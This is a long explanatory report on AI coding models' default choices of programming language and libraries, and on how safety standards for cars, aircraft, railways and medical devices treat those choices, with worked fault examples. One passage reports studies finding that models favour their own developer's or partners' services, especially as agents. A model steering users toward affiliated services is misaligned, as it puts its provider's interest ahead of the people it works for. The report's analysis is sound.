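Newer models still use a lot of Python, but their choices are more varied. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) required nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, to rebuild 200 existing programs in any language they chose, without seeing the source code. The originals were mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++, but the models used Python in 36% of their attempts.

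When Yang and colleagues required the models to use a different language from the original, Python's share rose to 51%. The requirement lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but slightly raised those of all three GPT models, so the languages the GPT models had chosen freely were not the best ones even for passing the tests. However, those tests compared the programs' outputs, and Python is a reasonable choice for a program that only has to give the right output.

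In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents carry out research projects in 13 areas of computer science. The agents wrote all their experiments in Python or as shell scripts (lists of operating system commands), and never used C, C++, Rust or Go, even for research on operating system design. However, most of the 13 areas concerned machine learning, where people also work mainly in Python.

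Models use a wider variety of languages for everyday requests than for benchmarks. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that in real ChatGPT conversations where the user had named no language, Python made up more than a third of the code, followed by Bash, C++, HTML and JavaScript.

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compared projects that use coding agents and began after August 2025 with older projects that also use them. Rust appeared in 5.3% of the older projects and 10.5% of the newer ones, while C fell from 3.0% to 2.2% and C++ from 2.9% to 1.3%. Robbes and colleagues point out that Rust suits agents because its compiler checks code extensively and gives detailed feedback. But the data do not show whether the developers or the agents chose the language.

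Some recent models also use fewer libraries and write more of the code themselves. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports tests of Claude Fable 5 on four small starter projects, using requests that named no product, such as "add caching". Fable 5 wrote its own code in 21.4% of the cases where the testers could identify a choice, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 20.5%. The figure for three earlier Claude models was between 11% and 14%. The direction of the change matters more than the exact percentages, because the projects were web applications and small Python and JavaScript programs, and Amplifying sells such tests to software vendors.

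A cache keeps recent results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. In one answer to a request for a cache, Fable 5 wrote it from scratch and let it return results up to 30 seconds old unless the programmer specified otherwise. That is harmless for the job listings in the starter project, but a cruise control that used a 30-second-old radar reading would be dangerous. When a model writes a component itself, it also sets the component's default behaviour, which no outside users have tried before.

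Models can favour services from their own developer or its partners. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested 13 models on tasks that needed an outside service, such as cloud storage. Some models chose affiliated services up to 18.8 percentage points more often than unaffiliated models did, and up to 39.2 points more often when they worked as agents. A first choice can also influence later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file of a project, it also chose Google 90.3% of the time in later files with unrelated jobs.

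That figure alone doesn't prove that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model that favours Google would often choose it anyway. The result for Qwen 3.6 Plus is more suggestive, because it chose its own developer's services for the first file in only 4.5% of cases, but in those cases they made up 77.8% of its later choices. Brake controllers don't use cloud storage, but an early choice of library or message format might persist in the same way.

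### Proposed causes

Nobody has established why models have these defaults. Public code contains a great deal of Python and many copies of the same popular libraries, which may explain part of the pattern, but Twist and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it. Python became GitHub's leading language by number of contributors only in 2024, so a model trained on an even sample of GitHub should use a wider mix of languages than these models did. They suggest that model developers are adding extra Python to the training data or rewarding it in later training. Many coding benchmarks are in Python, which would give developers a reason to do so. AI companies rarely publish the makeup of their training data, so outsiders cannot check.

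Models' default choices also depend on the language of the request. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models the same 60 questions about programming tools. In English, the three mostly agreed, and about 96% of their first choices were Western products, but the answers changed when the questions were in Chinese. This fits the idea that models repeat whatever is common in the text they learned from. A supplier whose engineers write requests in German or Japanese therefore cannot assume that the results of English tests apply to its own work.

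Model defaults may in turn change which languages and libraries are common. TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, and GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* presents this as a sign that AI is changing which tools developers choose. However, one language's rise doesn't show that AI caused it. If later models train on code that follows these defaults, their own defaults could plausibly grow stronger.

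### Requests for safety-critical software

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they described a safety-critical product to a model and let it choose the language. The experiments on car software don't show which language a model would choose, because researchers such as Umer, Öztop, and Kirchner and Knoll decided on C or C++ beforehand. A model given the words "brake controller" and the name of a small processor would probably write C, since most examples of such code are in C, but this is a guess.

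A team would normally specify the language for a brake controller, and an unsuitable one would be obvious. A model's default choice is more likely to remain in supporting programs, such as a script that compares test results with the expected values. Engineers may request these programs casually and review them less, but a fault in one could hide a fault in the brakes.

Agents may also add a library without mentioning it in their reply, as Lulla, Zhang and colleagues warn in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (June 2026). Teams can give agents a file of standing instructions, such as to avoid certain libraries, but Lulla and colleagues found no controlled experiment on what determines whether an agent imports a library or writes the code itself. They propose one using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

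Until there are results, an automated check is safer than an instruction. A team can set its build to fail whenever the code imports a library that is not on an approved list, and this works whether or not the model follows instructions. But if Requests were on the list, the program that downloads speed limits would pass the check and could still wait forever for a response.

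## How safety standards treat the choice of programming language

Safety standards rarely forbid a programming language by name, so an engineer will probably not find a rule against a model's choice of Python for a brake controller. The main standards treat a language as a possible cause of systematic faults rather than listing it as a hazard. The team therefore has to show that the language suits the job and restrict the use of its error-prone features.

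### A cause of faults, not a hazard

Hazards belong to the whole system, so engineers can rate the hazard of a car braking too late, but they can't give a hazard rating to C or Python. The same language may be used for a brake controller in one product and a fuel gauge in another, and a correct program causes no harm in any language.

A language that lets a program write past the end of a buffer should not count as a hazard under IEC 61508, even if the standard's definition is arguably broad enough to include it. Reading the definition that broadly would also make a tired programmer or a vague specification a hazard, and a hazard list with such entries would be useless for setting integrity levels. Engineers also identify hazards before they choose a language, because the integrity level determines how strict the choice has to be.

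The railway standard EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), is the most explicit about the role of the language, treating the choice as one of several layers of protection against systematic failures. The compiler finds some mistakes early, analysis tools and a coding standard deal with others, and testing has to find the rest. A language that catches fewer mistakes leaves more for the later layers to catch.

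Michell (2007) explained in *Safety considerations for programming systems* that safety engineers examine a language in advance because they have to predict what could go wrong and avoid it. Security specialists can learn from records of past faults, but in a safety-critical system a single fault may do too much harm.

When an AI model writes code in Python by default, the choice of language belongs in the analysis of what could make the car brake late, not on the list of hazards. If nobody has examined the language, the safety case has a gap, even if the language later turns out to be fine.

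### What IEC 61508 requires

The main rules are in four clauses of the software part of IEC 61508. Medoff and Grebe (2011), in *C/C++ Coding Standard Recommendations for IEC 61508*, summarise them:

- **7.4.4.10:** The language needs a compiler or other translator that someone has assessed as fit for purpose. The software may use only defined language features. The language must suit the application and the design method, and must help programmers detect mistakes.
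- **7.4.4.11:** If the language falls short, the team must justify using it and describe additional measures that make up for its weaknesses.
- **7.4.4.12:** The team must follow a suitable coding standard.
- **7.4.4.13:** The coding standard must set out good practice, forbid unsafe features and specify how to document the source code.

Clause 7.4.4.11 matters most in practice, because C does not meet all the conditions in 7.4.4.10. Part 7 of the standard describes a suitable language as fully and unambiguously defined, focused on the problem rather than a particular processor, and preferably in wide use. The language should also encourage small modules and other ways of limiting errors. IAR's *Keeping safe at C* finds that C clearly satisfies only the part of this description about wide use. IAR sells C compilers, so it has little reason to exaggerate the language's weaknesses.

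Part 7 also has a table that rates individual languages. According to IAR, C alone is not a recommended language, but C with a language subset, a coding standard and static analysis is "highly recommended". adesso's *Programming languages in safety critical applications* reports that this rating also covers C++ and applies up to SIL 4.

Python appears to be absent from the table, which covers languages that industry was already using for control systems, such as Ada, Pascal, Fortran and C. Its absence does not ban its use, since IEC (2010) describes the references in Part 7 as basic references or examples that may not represent the state of the art. The table is also sixteen years old.

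A team that wanted to write a brake controller in Python would have to justify the choice under clause 7.4.4.11, which would be difficult. Python checks most types only while the program is running, so text in place of a number may not cause an error until the car is on the road. Python also reclaims unused memory automatically (garbage collection), which can pause the program at a moment the programmer did not choose. The usual Python interpreter is a large C program that would run in the car and need its own safety evidence.

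These problems may be manageable. In a technical report on object-oriented software, IEC (2025) discusses garbage collection and memory allocation and proposes ways to reduce the risks. But C is much easier to justify when a brake command is due within 100 milliseconds.

### Behaviour that a language leaves open

The rule about using only defined features matters in C and C++ because a program in these languages does not always have exactly one meaning. Medoff and Grebe distinguish four ways in which the languages do not fully determine a program's behaviour.

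| Kind of behaviour | What the language allows | Example in C |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | Anything may happen, and the compiler need not warn | Copying a ten-byte message into an eight-byte buffer |
| Unspecified | The compiler picks one of several results and need not be consistent | In `decide(read_gap(), read_speed())`, either reading may come first |
| Implementation-defined | Each compiler's maker picks a result and documents it | A variable of type `char` can hold −5 with some compilers and not with others |
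| Locale-specific | The result depends on regional settings | A decimal comma instead of a decimal point |

Undefined behaviour is the most dangerous because a compiler may assume that it never happens. Suppose a programmer adds a positive safety margin to a distance and checks for integer overflow by testing whether `distance + margin` is less than `distance`. With ordinary signed integers, that could be true only after an overflow, which is undefined in C, so an optimising compiler may treat the condition as always false and remove the check. The check could work in an unoptimised test build but be missing from the software in the car.

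The 1999 edition of C has at least 190 undefined behaviours, according to IAR. Subsets such as MISRA C are meant in large part to keep programmers away from them. Testing is a weak defence because a test shows only what one version of one compiler did with the code. The next version may treat the same code differently, which is one reason a new compiler calls for a change impact analysis.

Other languages have similar problems. Michell thought it highly unlikely that any general-purpose language would be suitable without restrictions, since none of them fully defines how programs behave. Languages differ in how much remains usable once a team has excluded the doubtful features, and in how well tools can check the rest. DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reached a similar view after studying eight languages, including Ada and C, and advised restricting which features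 programmers may use.

Michell was writing for the group that maintains ISO/IEC 24772, a catalogue of weaknesses in programming languages. Each entry describes a weakness, or "vulnerability", how it can make a program fail and how to avoid it. The term includes weaknesses that attackers can't exploit. Earlier editions were technical reports, including the 2013 edition, which had an annex on Python. The general part became a full international standard in 2024. The group also advises language designers. It recommended, for example, that compilers offer the most thorough checking possible for type errors (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, 2017).

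A team can use the catalogue as a checklist, going through the entries for its language and deciding whether the compiler, the coding standard, an analysis tool or a test will deal with each weakness. The catalogue does not cover which language to use at each integrity level, a question Michell considered outside its scope.

### Cars, aircraft and railways

ISO 26262 takes a similar approach for cars. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis* reproduces the standard's criteria for a language, which include an unambiguous and comprehensible definition and support for dividing a program into well-separated parts. If a language doesn't meet some of the criteria, the team's coding guidelines or development tools have to cover them. Table 1 of the standard's software part lists nine topics for those guidelines, including low complexity, language subsets, strong typing,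 defensive programming and the handling of concurrent tasks.

DO-178C has no list of approved languages either. The team writes its own code standard, which names the language or subset and refers to documents that define it unambiguously. An unambiguous definition may require excluding some of the language's features. At level A, DO-178C also requires the team to verify any instructions the compiler adds that do not trace to a line of source code, such as checks that an array index is in range. A language whose compiler adds many such instructions can therefore take more work to approve, even if the extra checks make the program safer.

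Railway standards used to name programming languages but have largely stopped. The previous standard, EN 50128, highly recommended Ada from SIL 1 to SIL 4 but only recommended C and C++, according to *What is EN 50128?*, a page by AdaCore, which sells Ada tools. In Slovakia, EN 50716 finally replaced EN 50128 on 30 October 2026, as ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024) had announced.

The language table in EN 50716 lists seven properties a programming language should have, without naming specific languages. A language should have documented and defined operational semantics, meaning an exact account of what each construct does when it runs. It should also support modules, comments, strong type checking, static analysis, testing and the measurement of test coverage. The defined semantics are mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. The other six properties are highly recommended from SIL 1 upwards, so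 a team that does without one of them has to record why its alternative is acceptable.

Python meets several items on this list, including support for modules, comments and testing, and it has good coverage tools. It is weaker on type checking. Its reference manual leaves some details to each interpreter, so it does not fully meet the mandatory requirement. Neither does C, which has at least 190 undefined behaviours. CENELEC deals with this by asking the team to analyse the language for error-prone elements, such as C's pointers, and to control them through the coding standard.

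CENELEC's guidance also favours languages that do not support dynamic memory allocation (requesting memory while the program runs), unconditional jumps or recursion (a function calling itself). C supports all three, and Python supports all but unconditional jumps. A C programmer can write a brake controller without using any of them, but a Python program can't run without dynamic memory allocation, so no subset of Python can exclude it.

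### Minus seven divided by two

Moving code into or out of a language can introduce a fault even if the language defines its behaviour exactly. Whole-number division gives the same result in Python and C for positive numbers, but Python rounds down and C discards the fraction, so −7 // 2 is −4 in Python and −7 / 2 is −3 in C.

Suppose a radar reports how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is changing, in half metres per second, with a minus sign if the gap is shrinking. The software halves the number to get whole metres per second:

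```python
gap_change = raw // 2       # Python: -7 becomes -4
```

```c
gap_change = raw / 2;       /* C: -7 becomes -3 */
```

The symbol has to change because `//` starts a comment in C, and `/` looks like the obvious equivalent.

The cruise control divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time left before a collision, and starts braking when that time falls below 3.5 seconds. The true closing speed is 3.5 metres per second, so it should brake when the gap falls below 12.25 metres. The Python version uses a speed of 4 and starts braking at 14 metres, half a second early. The C version uses 3 and starts at 10.5 metres, half a second late. If a team tuned and tested the formula in Python and then used it in C, the car would brake one second later than in its tests.

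The rule about using only defined features would not catch this fault, because C has defined the result of division with mixed signs since 1999 and C++ since 2011. Before that, compilers could give different results, and Medoff and Grebe, working from the 1998 edition of C++, cite such division as an example of implementation-defined behaviour. Tests can easily miss the fault too, because both languages give −4 for −8 and differ only when the radar reports an odd negative number.

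Remainders cause worse problems. The ten-reading average might store its readings in an array with positions 0 to 9 and find the previous reading with `(newest - 1) % 10`, where `%` gives the remainder. If the newest reading is at position 0, Python correctly gives 9. C gives −1 for signed numbers, so the program reads memory before the start of the array, which is undefined behaviour.

Both languages handle −7 correctly, but the requirement was incomplete because it did not specify how to round, so the rounding depended on the programmer's language. "Round so that the car never brakes later than it should" would be a derived requirement, which the team would have to record and test whatever language it used.

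### What Rust still lacks

Rust is a compiled language designed to prevent most memory errors. Ordinary Rust code, known as safe Rust, cannot read a variable before it has a value or silently convert one number type to another, so the earlier comparison of a negative closing speed with an unsigned limit would not compile. Safe Rust also checks array positions, so a ten-byte message would stop the program instead of overwriting the brake limit.

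This is an improvement, but the team still has to decide what happens after the program stops. Rust requires a handler for such cases on small processors, and the handler might restart the computer. A brake controller that restarts during an emergency stop could be as dangerous as one with a wrong limit. Rust also rounds −7 / 2 to −3, as C does. Its compiler would accept code that averages ten readings and therefore reacts late when another car cuts in.

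In March 2026, the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium compared Rust with the software requirements of ISO 26262. Its members want to use Rust in safety-critical products, so their reports of gaps are fairly strong evidence that those gaps exist.

| What a car project may need | Rust in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| A qualified compiler | Several, up to ASIL D |
| Strong typing | Part of the language |
| Coding guidelines for safety-critical software | In preparation |
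| Statement coverage | Available |
| Branch coverage and MC/DC | Not available |
| Coverage measurement on the car's own processor | Only through special tracing hardware |
| Code generation from engineering models | Not available |
| A qualified operating system written in Rust | None |

Statement coverage shows whether the tests have run each statement, and branch coverage shows whether each decision has been both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at ASIL D.

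For example, a controller may brake if the radar is working *and* the gap is too small. Two tests with a working radar, one with a small gap and one with a large gap, give full branch coverage. MC/DC needs a third test in which the gap is small and the radar has failed. Without a tool that measures MC/DC, a team can still write the third test, but it will struggle to prove that a program with thousands of decisions isn't missing a similar one.

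A C project that switched to Rust might have fewer memory errors but lose some of its evidence. Which matters more depends on the product. The consortium expects fewer gaps at ASIL A and B than at C and D, and some of the missing tools may have become available since March. A team can also develop or qualify a tool at its own expense.

*Review Guidelines on Software Languages*, by Hecht, Hecht and colleagues, advised the US nuclear regulator in 1996 on languages for power plant safety systems. Its advice on Ada covered the 1983 edition rather than the 1995 revision because compilers for the revision were not yet mature enough. It also raised concerns about an older control language, PL/M, which its developer no longer supported. A plant using PL/M might struggle to keep the people and tools needed to maintain its software.

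A model that picked Rust because a request mentioned safety would give a sensible but partial answer. The choice also depends on the integrity level, the processor, the compiler and the tools that the team has already qualified, and a short request contains none of these.

### Where a default can enter a project with a fixed language

Even when a team chooses C for its brake controller, a model will probably write the test scripts in Python. If a script calculates expected speeds by dividing by two with `//` while the controller uses `/`, the results will differ by one for every odd negative number. This difference is useful if it makes someone ask how the software should round, but harmful if an engineer, or an agent that has to get the tests passing, simply allows a difference of one metre per second.

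Support tools help to build or check software but do not run in the finished product. For example, a model might write a short Python script that turns a spreadsheet of brake limits into a table in C. The script would not run in the car, but a rounding mistake in it would put the wrong limit in every car. CENELEC's examples of tools include programs that produce alarm levels and other settings. At SIL 1 and above, the team has to identify how such a tool could corrupt its output and what would prevent or catch that. The rules are stricter for some classes of tool than for others, but they apply to a twenty-line script as well as to a commercial product.

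CENELEC allows code from a prototype in the final system only if the code, its development and its documentation all meet the standard. Asking a model to translate a Python prototype into C may not avoid the problems of reusing prototype code, because the new C code can still rely on assumptions that hold in Python but not in C.

One of these assumptions is that a whole number can grow as large as it needs to, which is true in Python but not in C, where each number has a fixed size. Suppose the model translates the ten-reading average and stores the total, in centimetres, in an unsigned 16-bit variable, which can hold values up to 65,535. At 60 metres, ten readings add up to 60,000 and the average is right. At 70 metres they add up to 70,000, the variable wraps round to 4,464, and the average comes out at about 4.5 metres. The car then brakes hard on an open road. As with −7 / 2, C fully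 defines this behaviour, since its rules require unsigned numbers to wrap round.

Translating code from Python to C can also break its error handling. When a Python function fails, it usually raises an error that stops the program unless other code handles it, whereas a C program carries on if the calling code doesn't check the return value. A line-by-line translation could therefore let a failure that would have stopped the Python program go unnoticed in C.

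Programmers who know several languages make these mistakes too, and a good model may well avoid them. No published study seems to have measured how often models carry habits from one language into another in embedded software. A team can look for such faults by comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs, as long as these include odd negative numbers, failed readings and distances beyond 65 metres.

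A model may also default to a language the team doesn't know. CENELEC requires both implementers and testers to be competent in the relevant languages. If a model writes a support tool in Rust for a team of C programmers, the team may have nobody who can review it properly, even if the tool is excellent.

### Choices that a model makes

No standard or published draft seems to address an AI model choosing the programming language, and the main changes planned for IEC 61508 do not cover AI-written code.

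EN 50716's table of techniques for software architecture marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The accompanying guidance is about software that learns its behaviour from training data and then runs in the railway system (such as a program that recognises obstacles on the track), rather than AI-written code. Its main objections are that nobody can trace such software's behaviour to requirements or tell how much of it the tests have covered. If a model writes ordinary C code for a signal, engineers can read that code, trace it and measure its coverage.

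A draft amendment may settle the matter. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes it as a response to misunderstandings about the AI provisions. The amendment would explain that the table is mainly for designing safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It would also give guidance on how the AI provisions relate to support tools and programming languages. None of the other documents comes closer to the subject, but the notice does not mention a model choosing a language. The changes are meant to be broadly editorial, so new requirements are unlikely.

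The existing clauses still apply when a model chooses the language, because they do not depend on who or what made the choice. The team has to select a suitable language and, under IEC 61508, justify any shortcomings. It can accept a model's default after checking that the language is fit for the product, but it has to make that check when the code already works, too. Even C, which is probably the right language for the brake controller, needs a named subset, an assessed compiler and a coding standard.

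The coding standard is also a good place to address habits from other languages. CENELEC requires it to include measures against errors that programmers can make with the language and that later verification would not detect, based on an analysis of all the language's features. A team that uses models could add the differences between C and Python to that analysis. For example, the team might forbid direct division of signed numbers and require a single reviewed function that rounds in the specified direction. An automated check could then reject any other signed division, whether a person or a model wrote it.

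## How safety standards treat libraries and other existing components

A coding standard governs the code that a team writes, but a library contains code that people outside the project wrote. They decided how it reports errors, how long it waits and which other libraries it needs, and they can change any of this in the next version.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that watches a patient's blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when it falls below 90%. A model might write this:

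```python
import requests, time

while True:
    oxygen = requests.get(SENSOR_URL).json()["oxygen"]
    show(oxygen)
    if oxygen < 90:
        sound_alarm()
    time.sleep(1)
```

The program works as long as the bedside sensor responds. But the code sets no time limit, so Requests waits indefinitely for a reply, as it did in the program that downloads speed limits. If the sensor accepts the connection and then freezes, the program hangs at `requests.get` with the last healthy reading still on the screen. The patient's blood oxygen could then fall to 70% without an alarm.

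Requests is an existing component, meaning software not developed for this product under its safety standard. The standards allow such components if the team shows that each one is good enough for its new use.

### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes name libraries that don't exist, which leaves nothing to assess. Programmers usually install a library as a package from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, where anyone with an email address can publish. An attacker can therefore look for names that models tend to invent, publish harmful code under one of them and wait for someone to install it.

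*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, measured how often models invent packages. Sixteen models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder, wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the output and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

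Many of the invented names recurred when the same request was repeated, which makes them more useful to an attacker. The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. They found that 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did.

In the newest measurement, from November 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model.

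By these figures, the best models have hardly improved since 2024, but the comparison is rough. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models to list them. The requests had been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on them. Unlike coding agents, the models could not look up a package before naming it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which differ from a real package's name by one character. Within about six months, someone had registered roughly 1% of all the invented names, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

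Manufacturers that run small models in-house should expect many more invented software packages than users of the leading models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Retrieving relevant information for the models before they answered cut this to 11.5%.

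A brake controller written in C largely avoids the problem of invented packages, because C has no central registry like those for Python and Rust. The problem can still affect the controller's supporting Python scripts, or a controller written in Rust. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines invented packages in Rust. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails harmlessly, but if an attacker has registered it, the harmful code runs on an engineer's computer, where it could change a table of brake limits before anyone compiles it. Checking that a package exists doesn't protect against this, so a team needs a list of packages that someone has assessed.

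### Outdated functions and unneeded libraries

Developers sometimes deprecate a function, meaning they advise users to stop using it and may later remove it. Models learn from old code, so they can keep using such functions. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls in code from GPT-3.5 were to deprecated functions. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and there seems to be no comparable figure for the models of late 2026.

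*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examines whether a model uses a new function when the request describes the update. The paper counts the function as adopted even if the code calls it with the wrong parameters, so a high adoption rate would not mean that the code works.

Calling a removed function usually causes an error that someone notices, but a deprecated function still works. A safety team might prefer an old version because it knows that version's faults, but the risk is that nobody will fix faults discovered later. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) also describes components that have moved to a new address, which lets an attacker take over the old one.

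A change is harder to notice when a function keeps its name but behaves differently. Suppose version 1 of a network library stops waiting for a reply after five seconds and version 2 waits forever. A model trained on programs for version 1 would write the same line for either version. The line compiles and passes ordinary tests with both, but only version 1 reports a sensor that has stopped responding.

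Unneeded libraries are a less obvious problem, but the team still has to assess or remove each one. The closest available measurement is still Twist and colleagues' finding about unnecessary NumPy imports, which is based on models from 2024 or earlier.

### What a team has to show

IEC 61508 offers three ways to justify an existing component. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, explains what each one requires.

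| Route | The claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developers followed IEC 61508 | Proof of this at the right integrity level; any certificate must match the version and hardware in the product |
| 2 | The component has proved itself in use | Records of its operating hours, its faults and how people used it |
| 3 | A later assessment shows that it is good enough | Requirements for its new job, a design specification, and reviews and tests of all parts of the code |

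A team can combine these approaches. It might show that an old release is proven in use, assess the changes made since that release, and follow the full standard for all further changes.

Every component also needs a safety manual, which states how to configure it, what its users must and must not do, how it handles faults and which faults remain. A manual for Requests would list the indefinite wait, along with a rule such as "Always set a time limit." Open-source libraries rarely come with a safety manual, but the team can write one if it can justify the manual's claims. A component with no evidence to support an assessment cannot be used in a safety-related system.

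Route 3 is probably the most realistic for an ordinary open-source library, but it takes a lot of work. The team has to remove, disable, isolate or extensively test the functions it doesn't need, to show that they cannot interfere. For example, Requests can upload files and log in to websites, which the oxygen monitor never does. Requests also follows redirects by default, so a badly configured sensor could send the program to another patient's readings.

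One of the car industry's two main sets of rules for existing components is clause 12 in part 8 of ISO 26262, which covers the qualification of software components. The team using a component must specify what it has to do, how it behaves when something goes wrong and which faults are known, and then test it under both normal and failure conditions. Ahmann (2026), in slides on open-source software, presents this as a route for less complex applications. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium noted in March 2026 that most open-source Rust libraries had not been qualified this way, so each team would have to qualify them for its own use.

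For more complex components, ISO published a specification, ISO/PAS 8926, in 2024. The team classifies the component, partly by how uncertain its original development process was. This classification determines whether clause 12 is enough or the component needs tailored safety activities. Paccapeli and Paoloni, in *ISO-PAS 8926 Overview and ISO 26262 3rd ed Activity Planning*, present the specification as a way to evaluate complex software while keeping the structure of ISO 26262. Both work for Red Hat, which sells open-source software and would benefit from being able to have it evaluated this way.

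ISO/PAS 8926 also covers safety mechanisms that sit outside the component and detect and control its failures. In a car, a separate timer could detect that a network library has delivered no radar reading for 0.2 seconds and warn the driver. The team would then depend less on the library but would have to show that the timer keeps running when the library hangs.

DO-178C requires commercial and open-source components to meet the same objectives as new code. Reusing software that an authority has already approved is simpler. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the manufacturer first checks the software's earlier installations for safety-related problems in service, orders to correct unsafe conditions, and open problem reports, and plans how to resolve anything that could affect the new installation. The original approval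 can support the new one if this history is acceptable, the software level is high enough, and the code needs no changes.

### Whether popularity counts as evidence

A popular library is widely used, so its users have probably reported many of its faults. This is a sensible reason to prefer it to an obscure one, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable enough for a safety function.

A widely used library can quickly accumulate the required operating hours, but the other evidence is harder to produce. A continuously operating function at SIL 2 must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so by Ladkin and Littlewood's rule it takes three million failure-free hours to show this with 95% confidence. Ten thousand copies running continuously would reach that total in less than two weeks, and the 61508 Association accepts downloads as a record of how many copies exist. The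 team also has to justify its assumptions about how much those copies run, show that the density of faults is falling, and estimate how many faults went unreported, since people whose scripts hang tend to restart them without telling the library's developers.

In 2016, IEC published stricter conditions for proven-in-use software, which cover only SIL 1 and SIL 2. The team must document the input combinations, call sequences and timing that the new product will involve, and show that they occurred with the same relative frequency in earlier use. The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical to those in the earlier use. Software that meets the conditions on past use may still respond differently to the same inputs, because hidden internal states can affect it.

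The rule about frequency matters for the oxygen monitor because a library that satisfies millions of web developers could still make the monitor hang often in a hospital. Suppose that web servers accept a connection and then go silent once in a million requests, while sensors on a crowded hospital network do so once in 10,000. If the monitor makes about one request per second, it would hang about once in 12 days at the web servers' rate, but about once in three hours in the hospital.

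In aviation, a component's record of past use is called its "service history". *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) explains that DO-178C accepts service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives, but doesn't specify how much is enough. The manufacturer and the authority agree on that case by case. They compare the old and new operating environments, look at the trend in problem reports and check that the reporting system would have caught failures. A change to the software or hardware can invalidate all the service history recorded before it.

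Mutuel and colleagues worked through these criteria for the FAA and found that most paths ended in discarding the service history. They saw only limited potential for using it at level D, the lowest level at which a failure can still affect safety. They also proposed a simpler method based on the whole system, which would require changing the existing guidance.

One European guideline for ground-based air navigation software does set minimum periods of service. Mutuel and colleagues report that it requires at least one year without a failure at its second-strictest level and six months at the next, and does not allow the argument from service history at the strictest. By the same statistical rule as before, a year (8,760 hours) without a failure gives 95% confidence only that the software fails less than once in about 2,900 hours, or four months. Meeting such a minimum can therefore support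 other evidence but could not replace it.

ISO 26262 has a proven-in-use clause too, which calls for field data on the particular component and an analysis of changes since the data were collected. Popularity alone is not enough under any of these routes. The number of copies in use can help a team calculate operating hours, but a count of stars, downloads or mentions in other people's code cannot replace the other evidence required. Popularity may also become a weaker sign of quality as models write more code, because some libraries will gain users only because models use them by default.

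### A monitor that waits for ever

IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), known as IEC 62304, classifies a library like Requests as "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not made for medical devices, as well as older software without adequate development records. The amount of work the standard requires depends on the possible harm. The oxygen monitor would probably be in class C, the strictest, because a missed alarm could kill the patient.

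Here is what the process would involve for Requests, and whether each step would reveal the missing time limit.

| Step | Question about the library | Would it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What is it, who makes it and which version is in the product? | No, the answers are the same with or without a time limit |
| Requirements for the library | What must it do, and how well? | Yes, if someone writes "return a reading or an error within two seconds"; no, if someone writes "fetch the reading" |
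| Operating environment | What hardware and software does it need? | No |
| Risk analysis | How could its failure or an unexpected result contribute to a hazardous situation? | Yes, if someone considers a reply that never comes |
| Review of known faults | Does the published list for this version include anything dangerous? | Probably not, because the wait is intended behaviour |
| Integration and system testing | Does the complete program meet its requirements? | Only if a test sensor accepts a connection and then sends nothing |
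| Maintenance | Do new faults or new versions affect the device? | Perhaps, after someone reports a frozen screen |

The process gives the team two good opportunities to find the problem before testing, but both depend on someone considering what happens when a server doesn't reply. An engineer who chose Requests after reading its documentation would have seen a warning about time limits. When a model chooses it, perhaps nobody on the team has read that page. The process also cannot start until someone notices the import and adds Requests to the SOUP list.

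Testing can miss the fact that a program will hang if a sensor freezes after accepting a connection. The obvious test is to switch the sensor off. The operating system then usually reports a failed connection, immediately or after a delay, and the test passes because the program receives an error it can handle.

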